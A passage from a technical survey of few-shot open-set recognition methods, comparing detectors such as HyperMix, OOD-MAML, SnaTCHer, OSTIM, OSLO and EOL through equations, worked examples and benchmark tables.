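The first loss is zero only if the unknown text has a similarity of at most 0.4 to every prototype. The second is zero only if the known text has a similarity of at least 0.8 to the prototype of its own class $y$. Tan and colleagues added the second because they expected the network would otherwise satisfy the first by reducing all similarities, including those of known texts. If both margins held on new tasks, any cut-off between 0.4 and 0.8 would separate known from unknown texts perfectly. The softmax losses above do not provide this common scale.

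The tests used two datasets, Amazon and Conversation. Amazon has one task per product category, with positive and negative reviews as the two classes. The unknown test queries are reviews from other categories. Conversation contains messages to chatbots, and people labelled its unknown test messages. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the share of mistakes at the cut-off where the detector accepts unknown texts as often as it rejects known ones. Lower is better, and guessing gives 50%.

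| Training | Amazon | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 46.5% | 26.9% |
| With the margin for known texts | 47.8% | 27.6% |
| With the margin for unknown texts | 24.7% | 24.5% |
| With both margins (O-Proto) | 24.0% | 24.1% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the margin for unknown texts. The improvement was 22.5 points on Amazon but only 2.8 on Conversation.

The way the researchers built the Amazon tasks probably explains much of this difference. A positive review of an app has a lot in common with a positive review of a book. Training a network only to separate positive from negative reviews does little to preserve differences between products, so the network's equal error rate is close to that of guessing. O-Proto is trained to treat reviews from other product categories as unknown, and the test uses the same rule. On Conversation, by contrast, the unknown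 messages in training came from other chatbots, while those in the test were messages that people had judged to be out of domain.

Another reason for the smaller gain, according to Tan and colleagues, is that some of the chatbots served similar businesses. A message taken from one chatbot as an unknown example may have been a request the other was meant to handle, and pushing it away from the prototypes would then have been a mistake.

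The number of examples per class made little difference. On Amazon, O-Proto's equal error rate was 25.1% with five examples and 24.1% with 100. The gain came with slightly more classification errors on Amazon, where the share of known reviews given the wrong label rose from 7.3% to 9.1%, but with fewer on Conversation, where the share of errors fell from 32.5% to 29.6%.

### A separate score for known and unknown

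Instead of changing the class probabilities, a detector can learn its own score for whether a query is known. Wang, Vicol and colleagues proposed LCBO (Learnable Class Boundary) for this. As Kvinge and colleagues describe it, a small network $h$ scores each pair of prototype and query embedding, and the highest score is the confidence:

$$s(x) = \max_k h(c_k, z)$$

Because this score is not tied to softmax, it can be low for all classes at once. The function $h$ also receives the prototype itself, so it can learn different boundaries for different regions of the embedding. But it learns these boundaries from the base classes, and they may be wrong for unfamiliar data. LCBO did worse than MinDist in most of the GROOS tests.

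Mehta and colleagues tested a related method, the out-of-episode classifier, which turns detection into a yes-or-no question. With the sigmoid function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, its loss is

$$L = -\sum_{x\in Q_{\text{known}}} \log \sigma(s(x)) - \sum_{x\in Q_{\text{unknown}}} \log\bigl(1 - \sigma(s(x))\bigr)$$

In their version, however, $s$ is the logarithm of softmax confidence. If the largest probability is $p$, then $\sigma(\log p) = p/(1+p)$, which never exceeds ½. The loss is $\log(1 + 1/p)$ for a known query and $\log(1+p)$ for an unknown one, so training still raises softmax confidence on known queries and lowers it on unknown ones. The test therefore provides little evidence about a separate score such as LCBO's.

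This loss also rewards confidence on a known query even when the top class is wrong. That may be why accuracy fell from 78.9% to 77.5% on the 5-shot CIFAR-FS hypernetwork. The AUROC rose slightly, from 78.4% to 79.1%.

### HyperMix

HyperMix, the main method of Mehta and colleagues, extends outlier exposure by using Mixup in two ways. Mixup is a standard technique that trains a network on weighted averages of two images and their labels.

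One part, OOE-Mix, blends known and unknown queries. It averages a known image and an unknown one pixel by pixel, with weights $\lambda_m$ and $1-\lambda_m$, and averages their targets with the same weights. For example, a known dalmatian has a target of 100% for dalmatian, and an unknown malamute has a target of 20% for each of the five known classes. An equal blend of the two has a target of 60% for dalmatian and 10% for each of the other four classes. Training on such blends should make confidence decline gradually as an image becomes less like a known class. On CIFAR-FS, about two-thirds of the blends contained between 42% and 58% of the known image.

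The other part, ParamMix, adds blends of two support images. The classifier weights that the hypernetwork computes from each blend count towards the averages of both classes:

$$w_k = \frac{\sum_i \tilde{y}_{ik}\,\mathcal{H}(f(\tilde{x}_i))}{\sum_i \tilde{y}_{ik}}$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the hypernetwork, and $\tilde{y}_{ik}$ is the share of class $k$ in support image $i$. A blend that is 70% dalmatian and 30% lion therefore counts as 0.7 of an image in the dalmatian average and 0.3 in the lion average.

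The table compares the training methods on the hypernetwork by AUROC. The methods in the first row and the last three rows, which include HyperMix, use softmax confidence as the score at test time.

| Training | CIFAR-FS, 5 examples | CIFAR-FS, 10 examples | miniImageNet, 5 examples | miniImageNet, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known queries only | 78.38% | 81.42% | 72.70% | 75.24% |
| Out-of-episode classifier | 79.11% | 82.06% | 72.81% | 75.01% |
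| Outlier exposure | 81.68% | 83.14% | 73.81% | 74.84% |
| ParamMix | 79.24% | 82.23% | 73.87% | 75.46% |
| OOE-Mix | 81.11% | 84.08% | 74.75% | 76.66% |
| HyperMix | 82.43% | 83.20% | 75.03% | 77.50% |

With five examples on CIFAR-FS, HyperMix gained 4.1 points over training on known queries only, and plain outlier exposure gained 3.3. On miniImageNet, outlier exposure achieved about half of HyperMix's gain with five examples and none of it with ten. Mixing therefore matters more on miniImageNet, whose images are larger and more detailed.

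It is less certain that ParamMix helps. Adding it to OOE-Mix raised the AUROC by 1.3 points on CIFAR-FS with five examples but lowered it by 0.9 with ten. On miniImageNet, with the setting chosen on the validation data, one of the two images makes up only 1% of the blend on average. The added support images are almost exact copies of the originals, so mixing is unlikely to explain the 1.2-point gain from ParamMix with five examples.

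HyperMix also improved classification. With five examples, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 81.3% on CIFAR-FS and from 72.1% to 74.4% on miniImageNet. Most of the gain came from OOE-Mix, since outlier exposure without mixing raised accuracy by only about half a point.

HyperMix helped detection about as much as doubling the number of examples. Its 5-shot AUROC on CIFAR-FS was higher than the 10-shot AUROC of the hypernetwork trained only on known queries, and on miniImageNet the two were almost equal. The benefit to a user is still modest. At the cut-off that accepts 90% of known queries, the detector on CIFAR-FS accepted 54% of unknown queries instead of 58%.

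HyperMix improves the features and the classifier weights but doesn't change how the detector measures confidence. The classifier is still a linear layer followed by softmax, so its confidence can approach 100% for embeddings far from every class. All the unknown queries in the test are images near the known classes, so the gains come only from those.

HyperMix kept its advantage when some support images had wrong labels. With 40% of the labels wrong on CIFAR-FS, its AUROC was 66.4%, compared with 64.6% for plain outlier exposure and 63.9% for softmax confidence after ordinary training. On miniImageNet, outlier exposure did slightly worse than ordinary training at every noise level.

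### Results on a prototypical network

Outlier exposure made detection worse on the prototypical network of Mehta and colleagues. With five examples on CIFAR-FS, it lowered AUROC from 75.4% to 73.1% and accuracy from 80.1% to 78.3%. The out-of-episode classifier also lowered AUROC, to 74.3%, and accuracy, to 76.5%. With ten examples, both methods again lowered AUROC by more than a point.

They offer no explanation, but the two classifiers differ in what training can change. A hypernetwork has its own weights, which training can adjust to produce a more cautious classifier from the same embeddings. In a prototypical network, training can change only the feature extractor. To make a malamute ambiguous in one episode, it has to move the malamute's embedding, which also helps form the malamute prototype in other episodes.

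This conflict can't be decisive for every prototypical network, since Liu and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both improved theirs with unknown queries. Their networks may have had more room to improve. Mehta and colleagues pre-trained theirs on all the base classes, which may already have separated the classes well. The weight of the outlier loss may also matter. Mehta and colleagues tried 0.1, 1 and 10 and used 1, but do not report a separate choice for the prototypical network.

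### Learned fake examples

*OOD-MAML*, by Jeong and Kim, extends MAML by adding synthetic unknown images to the support set.

The method treats a 5-way task as five separate tasks, each with one known class. Each task has a classifier that outputs the probability that an image belongs to its class, for example that it shows a dalmatian. The five probabilities don't have to add up to 100%, so they can all be low. If all five are below a cut-off, the system rejects the image. Otherwise, it chooses the class with the highest probability.

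The support set of a one-class task contains only positive examples. If the classifier adapts to five images of dalmatians, all labelled 1, it can reach zero loss by outputting 1 for every image. To prevent this, Jeong and Kim add a few fake images labelled 0, usually three or five. Training optimizes their pixel values along with MAML's starting weights $\theta$. The classifier then adapts to a class in three steps.

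1. **Adapt to the shared fakes.** Take a gradient step on the real examples and the fakes. The fakes are the same for every class at this stage, so the classifier learns only a loose boundary.
2. **Sharpen the fakes.** Change each fake so that the adapted classifier is more likely to mistake it for a member of the class:
$$\tilde{v} = v + \beta \odot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_v L)$$
Here $v$ is the fake image, $L$ is the adapted classifier's loss, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Training also learns $\beta$, a positive step size for each pixel.
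3. **Adapt again.** Update the starting weights on the real examples, the original fakes and the sharpened ones.

Training still uses real images from left-out classes. After adapting to a class, the classifier processes 25 queries from that class and 25 from other base classes. The loss on these 50 images updates the starting weights, the fakes and the step sizes. The fakes thus become the images that best help the adapted classifier reject real unknown queries.

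Jeong and Kim illustrate the effect with a sunflower classifier. It gave one unknown image a 98.7% probability of being a sunflower after the first step and 26.7% after the third. In a plot of the features, the sharpened fake samples lay near the sunflowers, while the original ones were far away.

OOD-MAML was no less accurate than MAML at classifying queries from known classes. With five classes and five examples each on miniImageNet, it classified 60.4% of these queries correctly, compared with 59.3% for MAML. The same trained model works with other numbers of classes because each class has its own classifier. Its accuracy was 63.2% with three classes and 58.2% with seven.

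Rejecting unknown images gets harder as classes are added, because a single false match is enough to accept one. If each classifier independently accepted 10% of unknown images by mistake, five of them together would accept 41%.

### The dispute over the cut-off

In the version Jeong and Kim submitted for review, OOD-MAML used a cut-off of 0.5, while the competing detectors had cut-offs chosen to accept 95% of known images. One reviewer warned that the different rules could make the comparison unfair and recommended using the 95% rule for OOD-MAML too.

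Jeong and Kim agreed and repeated the test. They ran the classifier on 1,000 tasks from the training classes and chose the cut-off that accepted 95% of known images in those tasks. The cut-offs were 0.989 on Omniglot, 0.618 on CIFAR-FS and 0.526 on miniImageNet. These stricter cut-offs increased the share of unknown images rejected on all three datasets, for example from 45.6% to 54.9% on CIFAR-FS. The share of correct decisions to accept or reject barely changed, and the reviewer was satisfied.

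The published results suggest that the comparison is still uneven. Half of the test images are known, so the share of correct decisions is the average of the share of known images accepted and the share of unknown images rejected. The share of known images accepted therefore follows from the two published figures. In the table, ODIN is the extension of softmax confidence described earlier.

| Detector and dataset | Correct decisions | Unknown images rejected | Known images accepted (calculated) |
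|---|---|---|---|
| OOD-MAML, Omniglot | 97.1% | 99.2% | 95% |
| OOD-MAML, CIFAR-FS | 67.5% | 54.9% | 80% |
| ODIN with MAML, CIFAR-FS | 58.1% | 23.1% | 93% |
| OOD-MAML, miniImageNet | 62.1% | 67.7% | 56% |
| ODIN with MAML, miniImageNet | 51.2% | 12.1% | 90% |

A cut-off that accepted 95% of known images in the training classes apparently accepted only 56% in the new miniImageNet classes. OOD-MAML rejected far more unknown images than ODIN on the new classes, but it also rejected far more known ones. The 56% is calculated from published figures and needs some caution, because the same calculation gives more than 100% for several competing detectors, mostly on Omniglot, so at least some of the published figures must be inconsistent.

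The share of correct decisions is a fairer basis for comparison because it counts both kinds of mistake, and OOD-MAML still did best on it. On CIFAR-FS, 67.5% of its decisions were correct, compared with at most 61.3% for any other method at either of the two cut-offs tested. On miniImageNet, the figures were 62.1% and 56.7%. Jeong and Kim did not report AUROC, so their results can't be compared directly with those of PEELER or HyperMix.

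One of the other methods was a version of MAML with a sixth class for unknown images and the same kinds of fakes. It got only 55.3% of decisions right on CIFAR-FS and 54.2% on miniImageNet. The fakes alone therefore don't explain OOD-MAML's advantage, and splitting the task into one-class problems probably contributes much of it.

### Unknown queries unlike those in training

In the image tests of PEELER, HyperMix and OOD-MAML, the unknown queries came from the same dataset as the unknown queries in training. The test classes were new, but the kind of image and the way classes differ were the same as in training. The method may help less when unknown inputs come from elsewhere. Tan and colleagues' results on two text datasets support this concern, since the large improvement occurred where the test followed the same rule as the training.

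Kvinge and colleagues found a similar result in cross-dataset tests. GROOS was also trained on left-out classes, but after training on ImageNet, it did far worse on four of the five other datasets than on new ImageNet classes. They concluded that few-shot models are still far from rejecting unknown queries satisfactorily on data that differ greatly from their training data. They did not test versions of the detectors trained without unknown queries, so the training may have helped on other datasets, but not enough.

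Liu and colleagues report a more favourable result from video. They used their training procedure to find frames without a given object, with one to three frames of the object as the support set. Softmax confidence is always 100% when there is only one known class, so they rejected frames by their learned Mahalanobis distance. With one labelled frame, their method misclassified an average of 5.9 frames per object category, compared with 11.1 for an earlier method that also needed a labelled frame without the object. The earlier method was designed for video, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on unknown queries.

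Training on one type of unknown query can make another type harder to detect. Mehta and colleagues tested their networks on blends of two images from different known classes, treating the blends as unknown. ParamMix had an AUROC of 65.9% on these blends, compared with 61.0% for OOE-Mix, which trains on left-out classes, and 62.0% for the two methods combined. OOE-Mix did better than ParamMix on blends of a known and an unknown class, with 83.5% compared with 80.6%.

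## Comparing a query with the other prototypes and the other queries

The scores described so far evaluate each query alone, mostly by its distances to the prototypes. A detector can also check how well a query fits into the whole set of prototypes, or use the other unlabelled queries to estimate where the known classes lie.

### SnaTCHer

SnaTCHer, the detector in *Few-shot Open-set Recognition by Transformation Consistency*, replaces a prototype with the query and measures how much the set of prototypes changes. It needs a function $T$ that adjusts all the prototypes of an episode together. Few-shot researchers had already built such functions to make prototypes more distinct. For example, FEAT uses attention to add to each prototype a mixture of all the prototypes, weighted by learned similarities.

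SnaTCHer processes a query in four steps.

1. **Classify.** Transform the set of prototypes $P$ into $T(P)$ and find the transformed prototype nearest to the query's embedding $z$.
2. **Swap.** Go back to the original set and replace the prototype of that class with $z$. Call the new set $P^q$.
3. **Transform again.** Compute $T(P^q)$.
4. **Measure the change.** Add up the squared distances between matching members of the two transformed sets:
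$$s(z) = \sum_k \|T(P^q)_k - T(P)_k\|^2$$

The detector rejects the query if $s(z)$ is above a cut-off. A known query should resemble the prototype it replaces, so the replacement should leave the set almost unchanged.

For example, suppose $T$ rescales each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the five prototypes. Suppose also that one feature has the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and that the query replaces the last prototype.

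| Value of the query | Transformed prototypes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2, same as the prototype | −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71, 1.41 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.28, −0.70, −0.12, 0.46, 1.63 | 0.14 |
| 7 | −0.95, −0.63, −0.32, 0, 1.90 | 1.06 |

The query at 7 shifts the mean and variance of the whole set, so the four prototypes whose original positions did not change also move. They contribute 0.82 of the score of 1.06.

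This effect requires a non-linear transformation. If $T$ is linear, the change depends only on the difference between the query and the prototype it replaces, not on the positions of the other prototypes. If $T$ is the identity, the score is the squared distance to the nearest prototype, which ranks queries in the same order as MinDist.

Training uses no unknown queries. The paper argues against including them because detection performance depended on whether they came from classes close to the known ones or far from them.

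### How much the swap adds to distance

The paper compares SnaTCHer with softmax confidence and with distance to the predicted prototype on the same networks, which few other studies do. The table gives AUROCs on tieredImageNet with one and five examples per class. LTN, the paper's own transformation, combines rescaling across the prototypes with layer normalization.

| Transformation | Softmax confidence | Distance | SnaTCHer |
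|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% / 65.0% | 72.4% / 79.2% | 72.4% / 79.2% |
| Attention (FEAT) | 63.6% / 74.3% | 69.4% / 77.6% | 74.3% / 82.0% |
| Layer normalization | 64.1% / 69.3% | 68.9% / 68.9% | 74.1% / 79.7% |
| LTN | 64.9% / 69.7% | 69.8% / 76.2% | 75.0% / 80.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from using distance. Distance without any transformation beats softmax confidence by 12 points with one example and 14 with five. The best versions of SnaTCHer add less than 3 points to that.

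Even this small gain may not come from comparing the query with the other prototypes. Layer normalization rescales each prototype separately, so a swap changes only one member of the set. SnaTCHer still reaches 74.1% with it in 1-shot episodes, within a point of the best result. A likely explanation is that SnaTCHer passes the query through the same transformation as the prototypes, whereas the distance score compares an untransformed query with a transformed prototype. In 5-shot episodes, attention is 2.3 points ahead of layer normalization, so the other prototypes may help more there. (The repeated 68.9% for distance with layer normalization is probably a copying error.)

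### The ratio of the two smallest distances

One of the baselines divides a query's distance to the nearest prototype by its distance to the second-nearest. The ratio is near 0 when the query clearly belongs to one class and near 1 when two classes are about equally close. In *Supplementary Material of Few-shot Open-set Recognition by Transformation Consistency*, Jeong, Choi and Kim adapt this baseline from ordinary open-set recognition by measuring distances to prototypes.

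Like softmax confidence, the ratio measures how much closer a query is to one class than to another. Softmax confidence doesn't change when the same amount is added to all the squared distances. The ratio doesn't change when all the distances are multiplied by the same factor, so a query at distances 1 and 3 gets the same ratio as one at distances 10 and 30.

The ratio handles very remote queries better than softmax over squared distances. With prototypes at (0, 0) and (2, 0), softmax gives a query at (−10, 0) a probability close to 1 of belonging to the first class. The ratio for that query is 10/12, or 0.83, and it approaches 1 farther out because the two distances cannot differ by more than 2. A cut-off of 0.6 accepts a query on this line into the first class only if it lies between −3 and 0.75.

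The next table compares AUROCs over 600 episodes, each with 75 known and 75 unknown queries. OpenMax, an established open-set method, models extreme values of the logits. PEELER, a method by Liu and colleagues, trains on unknown queries.

| Detector | miniImageNet, 1 / 5 examples | tieredImageNet, 1 / 5 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network, softmax confidence | 51.8% / 60.4% | 60.7% / 65.0% |
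| Distance ratio | 57.0% / 63.4% | 62.7% / 69.8% |
| OpenMax | 62.6% / 62.3% | 60.1% / 65.5% |
| PEELER | 60.6% / 67.4% | 65.2% / 73.3% |
| SnaTCHer with attention | 68.3% / 77.4% | 74.3% / 82.0% |

The ratio beats softmax confidence by 2 to 5 points, but on tieredImageNet it is more than 9 points behind the plain distance in the previous table. Dividing by the second distance evidently discards a lot of useful information. SnaTCHer has the highest AUROC in every column, and its classification accuracy is the same as FEAT's because it only adds a detector to FEAT.

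SnaTCHer's lead over simple methods shrank when Boudiaf and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 with centred and rescaled embeddings. On miniImageNet, SnaTCHer reached 70.1% with one example and 76.6% with five. A k-nearest-neighbour detector, which measures distance to the support examples, reached 70.9% and 76.2%. OpenMax rose to 71.3% and 77.4%, so centring and rescaling the embeddings mattered more than the choice between these detectors. SnaTCHer kept a lead of 1.7 points over nearest neighbours only on 5-shot tieredImageNet tasks.

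### Other datasets, more classes and a fixed cut-off

SnaTCHer has a much larger advantage over softmax confidence when the unknown queries come from a different dataset than the known classes. Jeong and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet classes, then used bird species from CUB as the known classes and other ImageNet classes as the unknown ones. In 1-shot episodes, PEELER's softmax confidence had an AUROC of 48.0%, slightly worse than guessing, while the best version of SnaTCHer reached 99.0%. When both groups were bird species, the figures were 57.3% and 69.9%.

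They also plotted the size of PEELER's logits, which reflects absolute distance. Logit size separated birds from other images well, although the softmax probabilities computed from the same logits overlapped for the two groups. This suggests that a plain distance score would also have done well, but they did not report its AUROC.

Liu and colleagues had the surprising result that AUROCs were higher in 10-way episodes than in 5-way ones. Jeong and colleagues also took a network trained on 5-way episodes and, without retraining it, tested it with up to 20 known classes. AUROC fell as classes were added, for both PEELER and SnaTCHer. The improvement Liu and colleagues saw therefore probably came from training on harder episodes.

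SnaTCHer can have a good AUROC and still have a poor cut-off. In each episode, the cut-off was the distance between the average prototype and the prototype farthest from it. With this cut-off, two versions of SnaTCHer with AUROCs of 82% on 5-shot tieredImageNet tasks made only 54% and 55% of decisions correctly. A third version, with an AUROC of 81%, made 71% correctly.

### Residuals in a 2026 video benchmark

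A distance reduces the difference between a query and its nearest prototype to one number. In the 2026 action benchmark, Berti and colleagues instead give the whole difference vector, or residual, to a small network, which learns from known and unknown queries whether to accept a query. The network can therefore weigh a deviation in one direction more heavily than an equally large deviation in another when deciding whether to reject a query.

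With five examples per class, the residual detector raised AUROC across the five datasets by 7 to 18 points over STRM's softmax confidence and by 1 to 6 points over SAFSAR's largest logit. Part of the gain comes from training on unknown queries. On NTURGBD, for example, STRM's AUROC rose from 74.7% to 85.7% when training only flattened the probabilities of unknown queries, and to 92.3% with the residual detector. On HMDB51, an extra learned class did slightly better than the residual detector (78.9% compared with 77.6%). The benchmark's results do not include SnaTCHer or any method that uses the other queries.

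### Why using the other queries can harm detection

Transductive classification uses all the queries of an episode together. In Boudiaf and colleagues' tests, a 5-way 1-shot episode has five labelled images and 150 queries, including 15 from each known class. If these 15 form a cluster, its centre is a better estimate of the class mean than a single support image. The classifier can move its prototype to that centre without knowing the queries' labels.

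Most transductive methods assume that every query belongs to a known class. Boudiaf and colleagues tested five of them on episodes in which half the queries came from unknown classes, and used softmax confidence to detect those queries. The baseline is SimpleShot, which classifies each query separately.

| Method, miniImageNet | Accuracy, 1 / 5 examples | AUROC, 1 / 5 examples |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleShot | 65.9% / 81.7% | 65.0% / 70.6% |
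| LaplacianShot | 70.6% / 82.9% | 53.1% / 57.2% |
| BD-CSPN | 69.4% / 82.7% | 58.0% / 61.3% |
| LR-ICI | 68.2% / 81.8% | 50.0% / 51.8% |
| TIM | 67.5% / 82.5% | 62.5% / 67.2% |
| PT-MAP | 66.3% / 78.1% | 59.1% / 62.8% |

All five methods classified known queries more accurately than SimpleShot in 1-shot episodes but were worse at detecting unknown ones. LaplacianShot gained almost 5 points of accuracy and lost 12 points of AUROC. The drop in AUROC means that these methods raise the confidence of unknown queries until it is close to that of known ones.

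TIM (transductive information maximization) adjusts the prototypes to lower the entropy of every query's class probabilities, so it pushes each query toward a confident label even when no label is right. Boudiaf and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that unknown queries tend to start in the range where the entropy changes fastest, so the optimization acts most strongly on them.

This is easy to see with two classes. If one logit leads the other by $s$ and the larger probability is $p$, increasing the lead lowers the entropy at a rate of $s\,p(1-p)$. The rate is 0.22 at a confidence of 82%, 0.08 at 98% and 0.007 at 99.9%. An unknown query that starts at 82% is therefore pushed about three times as strongly as a known query at 98%.

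### OSTIM

Open Set Transductive Information Maximization (OSTIM), the 2022 method of Boudiaf and colleagues, gives TIM an additional class for unknown queries. It centres every embedding on the mean of the episode, rescales it to length 1 and uses cosine similarities to the prototypes as logits. The logit of the additional class is minus the average of the others:

$$\ell_{N+1} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\ell_k$$

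The outlier logit is the negative of the query's average cosine with the known prototypes, which is like placing an imaginary outlier prototype opposite the average known prototype. A query with cosines of 0.8, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.2 has an outlier logit of −0.12, well below 0.8, so it is assigned to the first known class. If all five cosines are −0.2, the outlier logit is 0.2 and the query is classified as an outlier.

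Centring helps to put unknown queries on the outlier's side, because the centred embeddings of an episode add up to zero. If the embeddings of known queries point towards the known prototypes on average, those of unknown queries must point in the opposite direction on average.

OSTIM then adjusts the prototypes by gradient descent to minimize

$$-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\log p(y\mid x) \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{N+1}\bar p_k\log\bar p_k \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q}\sum_{k=1}^{N+1}p(k\mid x)\log p(k\mid x)$$

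Here $S$ is the support set, $Q$ is the batch of queries, and $\bar p_k$ is the average probability of class $k$ over the batch. The first term keeps the predictions for the support images correct. The second spreads the queries across the classes, which prevents the classifier from putting them all in one. The third, weighted by $\alpha$, makes each prediction confident. An unknown query can now satisfy the third term if the additional class gets a high probability.

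OSTIM's 5-shot AUROC on miniImageNet was 83.8%, compared with 67.3% for TIM and 76.6% for nearest neighbours. Its accuracy, 82.8%, was about the same as TIM's. When Boudiaf and colleagues learned a separate outlier prototype during optimization instead of defining the outlier from the existing prototypes, accuracy in 1-shot tieredImageNet episodes did not change, but the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) fell from 78.7% to 71.1%. Adjusting the prototypes mainly helped classification, raising accuracy from 71.6% to 74.8% but AUPR only from 77.5% to 78.7%.

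### Open-set likelihood optimization

In 2023, Boudiaf and colleagues replaced the additional class with a weight for each query. Their method, open-set likelihood optimization (OSLO), estimates a weight $\xi_i$ between 0 and 1 that is high if query $i$ seems known. It also estimates the share $a_{ik}$ of the query that belongs to each class $k$. It chooses these values and the prototypes $c_k$ to maximize

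$$\sum_{i\in S\cup Q}\xi_i\sum_k a_{ik}\log p(x_i,k) \;+\; \sum_{i\in Q}\bigl[\lambda_a H(a_i)+\lambda_\xi H(\xi_i)\bigr]$$

Each class is a round cluster, so $\log p(x_i,k)$ is $-\tfrac12\|z_i-c_k\|^2$ plus a constant. The first sum is larger when prototypes lie close to the embeddings, but a query with a low weight adds little to it. The entropies $H$ discourage extreme weights and assignments, and the two $\lambda$ values control how strongly. Support images always have a weight of 1 and keep their labels.

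OSLO repeats three updates, each of which has an exact formula.

1. **Update the weights.** With $\sigma$ as the sigmoid function,
$$\xi_i = \sigma\Bigl(\frac{1}{\lambda_\xi}\sum_k a_{ik}\log p(x_i,k)\Bigr)$$
2. **Update the class shares.** Make $a_{ik}$ proportional to $p(x_i,k)^{\xi_i/\lambda_a}$. A query with a weight near 0 gets almost equal shares for all classes.
3. **Update the prototypes.** Take the average of the embeddings, weighted by $\xi_i a_{ik}$.

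The detector rejects queries with low final weights. Unlike softmax confidence, the weight falls when all the distances increase by the same amount.

A one-dimensional example shows why the weights help. A class has its true mean at 0, one support image at 1 and four known queries that average 0. Two unknown queries at 4 are also closest to this class. An unweighted average of all seven images puts the prototype at 1.29, farther from the true mean than the support image alone. With weights of 1 for the support image, 0.9 for each known query and 0.1 for each unknown one, the prototype moves to 0.375, closer to the known queries and farther from the unknown ones.

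Boudiaf and colleagues measured the same effect on 1-shot miniImageNet tasks.

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| After the first update of the weights | 66.6% | 71.8% |
| After optimization without the weights | 69.4% | 65.0% |
| After optimization with the weights | 71.7% | 74.9% |

Using the batch without the weights cost 7 points of AUROC, and using it with them gained 3.

The main tests covered five datasets. The tests on birds, aircraft and fungi used a network trained on tieredImageNet. Boudiaf and colleagues chose OSLO's settings on miniImageNet and kept them the same throughout. Besides the two standard networks, they tried ten pre-trained models with three kinds of architecture on 1-shot fungi tasks. OSLO beat the combination of SimpleShot and nearest neighbours with all ten, and reached 79% accuracy and an AUROC of 81% with a vision transformer.

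In 5-shot episodes, OSLO had an accuracy of 83.4% and an AUROC of 82.6% on miniImageNet, and 86.4% and 86.9% on tieredImageNet. OSTIM's AUROC was about 1 point higher on both datasets, but its accuracy was slightly lower. DNPG, which Zhang and colleagues developed and which learns negative prototypes, had an AUROC of 83.6% on 5-shot miniImageNet without using other queries. These results come from different papers, but they suggest that good training can make up for not having a batch of queries. OSLO's practical advantage is that it works with an existing network without retraining.

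### The size and composition of the batch

A transductive detector needs a batch of queries, and its decision on one query can depend on the others in the batch. OSLO did little better than SimpleShot with nearest neighbours when the batch had only one query from each known class and five unknown queries, but its detection improved with more queries.

The number of unknown classes also matters. The standard test draws 75 unknown queries from only five classes. When Boudiaf and colleagues drew them from all the remaining test classes, OSLO's AUROC fell but was still the highest in the comparison.

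The standard test also fixes the share of unknown queries at 50%, which a user can't count on. *EOL* (Ochal, Patacchiola and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as a weakness of OSTIM. In a standard episode, OSTIM's additional class has to hold 75 queries and each known class 15, but the part of the objective that spreads queries across classes is lowest when all six classes hold 25 each.

Enhanced Outlier Logit (EOL) decides whether to accept a query separately from choosing its class. It converts the energy of the known classes' logits into a probability that the query is known, and applies softmax only to the known classes. A setting $b$ represents the expected share of unknown queries and changes the balance between known and unknown queries in the objective. EOL also learns a scale and a shift for each class's logits while it processes the batch.

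Ochal and colleagues compared the methods on 5-shot miniImageNet tasks with 150 queries. The last column shows the average over tests with low, equal and high shares of unknown queries.

| Method | Accuracy, half unknown | AUROC, half unknown | AUROC, varied shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | – | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| OSLO | 83.3% | 82.6% | 80.6% |
| OSTIM | 82.6% | 83.8% | 82.0% |
| EOL | 84.6% | 87.2% | 84.5% |

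EOL did best in both settings, but it also lost the most AUROC when the share of unknown queries varied. A separate test shows that the loss occurs mostly when few queries are unknown. EOL's AUROC was 89.8% when 80% of queries were unknown, 87.4% at 50% and 77.9% at 20%. Nearest neighbours score each query separately, so their AUROC should stay near 76% whatever the share. EOL's advantage over them therefore shrinks from about 11 points at 50% to less than 2 at 20%.

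The best value of $b$ was about 0.3 when 20% of queries were unknown, 0.5 when 50% were, and 0.7 when 80% were. To choose $b$, a user would have to guess this share before knowing which queries are unknown. Ochal and colleagues leave estimating $b$ from the batch to future work.

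## Few-shot detection with vision-language models

A vision-language model can recognize a new class from its name alone. Most researchers in this area use CLIP, which OpenAI trained on a very large set of captioned web images. They also use "few-shot" for a different task from 5-way episodes, one in which a softmax score detects unknown images much better.

### Text prototypes and a larger task

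CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce embeddings of the same dimension. Training moves each image's embedding towards that of its caption and away from those of other captions. To build a classifier, a user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dalmatian". The text encoder turns the sentence for class $k$ into a text prototype $t_k$. The classifier assigns an image with embedding $z$ to the class whose text prototype has the highest cosine similarity to $z$. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled images.

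The usual test treats the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k as known. A one-shot classifier therefore learns from 1,000 labelled images and a 16-shot classifier from 16,000, compared with 25 in a 5-way 5-shot episode. The unknown images come from the datasets iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (both scenes), and Textures. The image encoder is usually ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer.

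Results on this test can't be compared with 5-way results, so an AUROC of 94% on ImageNet-1k is no evidence that a method would beat one with 84% on 5-way miniImageNet. Most of the unknown images look quite different from the known ones, whereas in miniImageNet episodes both come from the same dataset. CLIP also learned its features from web images of all kinds rather than from 64 base classes. The list of known classes never changes, so the AUROC is measured on one large task instead of averaged over hundreds of small ones. Papers also report FPR95, which is the same measure as FPR@90 but with a stricter cut-off that accepts 95% of known images.

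### Maximum concept matching

Ming and colleagues proposed the standard zero-shot detector, maximum concept matching (MCM), in 2022. It is softmax confidence computed from text prototypes:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{\cos(z,\,t_k)/T}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(z,\,t_j)/T}}$$

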